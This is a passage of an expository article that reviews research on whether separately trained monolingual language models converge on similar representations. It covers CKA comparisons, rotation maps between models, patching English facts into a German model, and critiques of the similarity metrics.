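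These results show that geometry alone can be enough to match corresponding vectors. But vec2vec's training passages were all in English, so it matched vectors across models, not languages. Developers also train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, which makes two such models more likely to have similar geometry than two models that only predict words.

### Nine languages and nine separate models

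Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to autoregressive models trained on different languages. Their main models, from the Goldfish family, each have 125 million parameters and were trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language: English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese or Japanese. The models have the same architecture but separate vocabularies and weights.

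The researchers ran translated sentences through all nine models and averaged the token vectors in each sentence, giving more weight to later tokens because their vectors can reflect more of the sentence. The table shows the average CKA in the last layer and includes a comparison of five larger models from different research groups.

| Models compared | What the vectors represent | Translations matched | Sentences shuffled |
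|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 36 language pairs | sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish, 36 language pairs | single words in context | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| five larger models, 10 pairs | sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Matched translations scored higher than shuffled ones for every pair of languages. The appendix's values for the individual Goldfish pairs average about 0.80 and 0.24, so the first row isn't exact, but the gap is nearly the same. Agreement was much weaker for single words than for whole sentences.

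Models were more similar when their languages had similar grammar, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between CKA and syntactic distance. Models that predicted their own language better were also more similar to models of other languages, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Part of that rise could come from network size, since the models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have only 39 million parameters. But CKA also rose between 100 and 1,000 megabytes, where the size stayed the same. Still, a model was more similar to a smaller-data model of its own language than to one of any other language.

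The five larger models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The Polish model has the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, and wouldn't count as monolingual if its developers started from Qwen's weights. That possibility can't explain the result, because the four pairs that include the Polish model had some of the lowest scores, and the other six averaged 0.76.

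Zhou and colleagues then fitted maps between the Goldfish models. They had about 5,000 translated sentences for each language pair and used 80 percent of them to fit the map. For each remaining sentence, they checked whether its mapped vector was closest to the vector of the correct translation. The table gives averages for the last layer.

| Map | Correct among test sentences | Correct with the fitting sentences added as candidates | Mean squared error |
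|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| linear map with a shift | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

The rotation found more translations than the two more flexible maps, although it left larger errors. The researchers suggest that the flexible maps reduce the error by stretching the space, which changes the angles the search depends on. The middle layers gave better results. In the best layer, with the larger set of candidates, the rotation found 98.1 percent of translations from English to French and 92.2 percent from English to Arabic.

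The two models must arrange sentences in a similar way, because a rotation can't produce this result from unrelated vectors. The 4,000 sentences used to fit the rotation supply about 3 million values to match, roughly ten times its degrees of freedom. The rotation also worked on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

The match is far from complete, though. In the eighth layer, the remaining error between English and four other languages, measured over all sentences together, was 79 to 93 percent as large as the target vectors. Most of this error lay outside the directions in which the target vectors vary most. The models represent the main distinctions between sentences similarly but differ in many smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that these differences matter little for the model, but good retrieval alone can't establish that.

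### Inserting an English fact into a German model

To test whether a model can use another model's vectors, the researchers adapted the method that Dumas and colleagues used inside Llama 2. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and saved the vector at the country's name in every layer. They then gave the German model a prompt about another country and, from a chosen layer upward, replaced its vectors at the country's name with the rotated English ones. They reused the rotations fitted on averaged sentences, without further training.

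A trial counted as a success if the change made the capital from the English prompt more probable in the German model. The 30 countries gave 30 × 29 = 870 trials for each language. The success rate was between 66 and 85 percent across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. When the researchers inserted the receiving model's own vector for the other country, which shows roughly the best any map could do, the success rate was between 76 and 98 percent. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors succeeded less often than that.

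The paper describes this as flipping the model's prediction, but a trial counts as a success whenever the inserted capital becomes more probable. For example, if Paris rises from 1 to 2 percent while Tokyo stays at 60, the trial is a success even though the model would still answer Tokyo. A vector that conveyed only "a country in Europe" might be enough to make Paris more probable in a prompt about Japan. The researchers also used a stricter measure, which requires the inserted capital to gain more probability than the original one. They excluded the linear map from their main results partly because it failed this test, but they report the rotation's success rates using the looser measure.

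They also chose the starting layer separately for each language, from eight options, to separate the rotation and the same-model result from the controls, which favours high scores. For German, the rate was 85 percent with the chosen layer and 79.7 percent with the start fixed at the second layer. The 870 trials also reuse the same 30 facts, so they provide less evidence than 870 independent trials would.

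The researchers tested six other kinds of fact between English and German, keeping the start fixed at the second layer. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Fact | Trials | German model's own vector | Rotated English vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of a country | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| country of a city | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| continent of a country | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
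| city of a landmark | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| author of a work | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| composer of a work | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The rotated vector did better than the random one for every kind of fact, and the difference was clear for the first four. Random vectors made the inserted continent more probable only 5.3 percent of the time, so 50 percent isn't the right baseline for every question. In the two smallest sets, the rotated English vector beat the German model's own vector, which suggests those figures are mostly noise.

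All these facts link one name to another, and the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. The experiment is good evidence that a German model can use some of what an English model represents about a country, but it provides little evidence about whether the same holds for grammar or the meaning of a whole sentence.

### Can the similarity scores be trusted?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that CKA can rise with network size even when two sets of vectors have nothing to do with each other. The chance level grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair scores higher by luck. To correct for this, they shuffle the items many times and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected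 score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

where *s* is the original score, and it is set to zero if *s* is below *τ*. They applied this to the models that Huh and colleagues had compared on images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

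The objection weakens the comparison between languages only slightly. Zhou and colleagues compared the last layers of equally wide models, so they didn't search for the best pair of layers, and they reported shuffled scores. They shuffled each pair only once, but if we use 0.17 as a rough value for *τ*, the corrected score is still (0.78 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.73.

However, shuffling doesn't rule out every other explanation. A sentence and its translation usually have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, and shuffling destroys these similarities along with the match in meaning. A few high-variance directions can also dominate CKA, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If one of these directions encoded sentence length, CKA could be high between models whose representations had little else in common. The search for translations is better evidence, because length alone can't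 identify the right sentence among a thousand.

Nearest-neighbour measures have a different weakness, which is that their scores depend on how many items there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison of images and captions with far more items. They counted how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The average share was 0.135 with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models only because there is just one other car. With millions of items, the nearest image in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in the language model describes a car of the same make.

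When two models were trained on the same kind of data, their agreement stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections. This is encouraging for comparisons between languages, since both models are trained on text. But the text example compared two sizes of one English model, which should have higher agreement than an English and a Chinese model. The rotation's accuracy fell from 88.7 to 77.5 percent when the number of candidates grew from about 1,000 to 5,000, and searching a million sentences would be much harder.

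Researchers disagree about how much of the Platonic hypothesis survives these findings. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but sees no consensus on what the models converge to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the hypothesis requires the strongest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, shows one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need task-based tests. Passing Chinese vectors to an English parser and inserting English facts into a German model are tests of this kind, so they matter more here than a high CKA score.

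Foreign text in the training data is unlikely to explain the agreement. Zhou and colleagues audited 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus and found at most 0.1 percent English. That would be about 1 megabyte in a 1,000-megabyte corpus, less than the smallest amount of text they used to train any model. Like the estimates by Blevins and Zettlemoyer, the audit can miss short phrases inside other sentences, and it didn't cover the five larger models. But a German model was tested on German sentences, and stray English would mainly teach it about English ones.

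Similar subject matter is harder to rule out. Texts in different languages report the same events and describe the same places, and some web pages are translations of others. Two models could converge because their corpora cover the same topics in similar proportions. This would still be convergence without joint training, but it would depend on the choice of texts as well as the languages. Researchers could test how much the choice of texts matters by training the German model on medical text and the English one on novels, then comparing them on news.

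### "Can be aligned" and "is aligned"

Before the rotation, the German vector nearest to an English one almost never belonged to the right translation. A classifier trained on the English model's vectors would therefore be useless on the German model's. The two sets of vectors align only after the rotation, which Zhou and colleagues fitted on thousands of translated sentences.

Aligning the models may not require translations. Researchers have aligned static word vectors without a dictionary, and Jha and colleagues did the same for English embedding models. Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic experiments suggest that items can be matched by their relations alone, if those relations rule out every wrong pairing. But Zhou and colleagues didn't try to find the rotation without translated sentences, and vec2vec's instability suggests that such an attempt could easily fail.

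A jointly trained network has to align the languages by itself during pretraining, and it doesn't always succeed. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, a linear map could align the two clones of English about as well as it could align two separate models, but the network had not aligned them itself. Similar structure in two languages therefore makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Shared tokens may help by giving the network a few fixed points for the alignment.

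Artetxe and colleagues connected the languages differently, by training new embeddings for the body of an English model. A rotation has far less freedom than new embeddings, so success with it is stronger evidence that the L2 model had learned similar features on its own. Researchers haven't evaluated the two methods on the same test. They could train question-answering layers on an English model, give those layers rotated vectors from a separate Spanish model, and use XQuAD to measure how much of the transfer remains when the Spanish model has never had to adapt to the English one.
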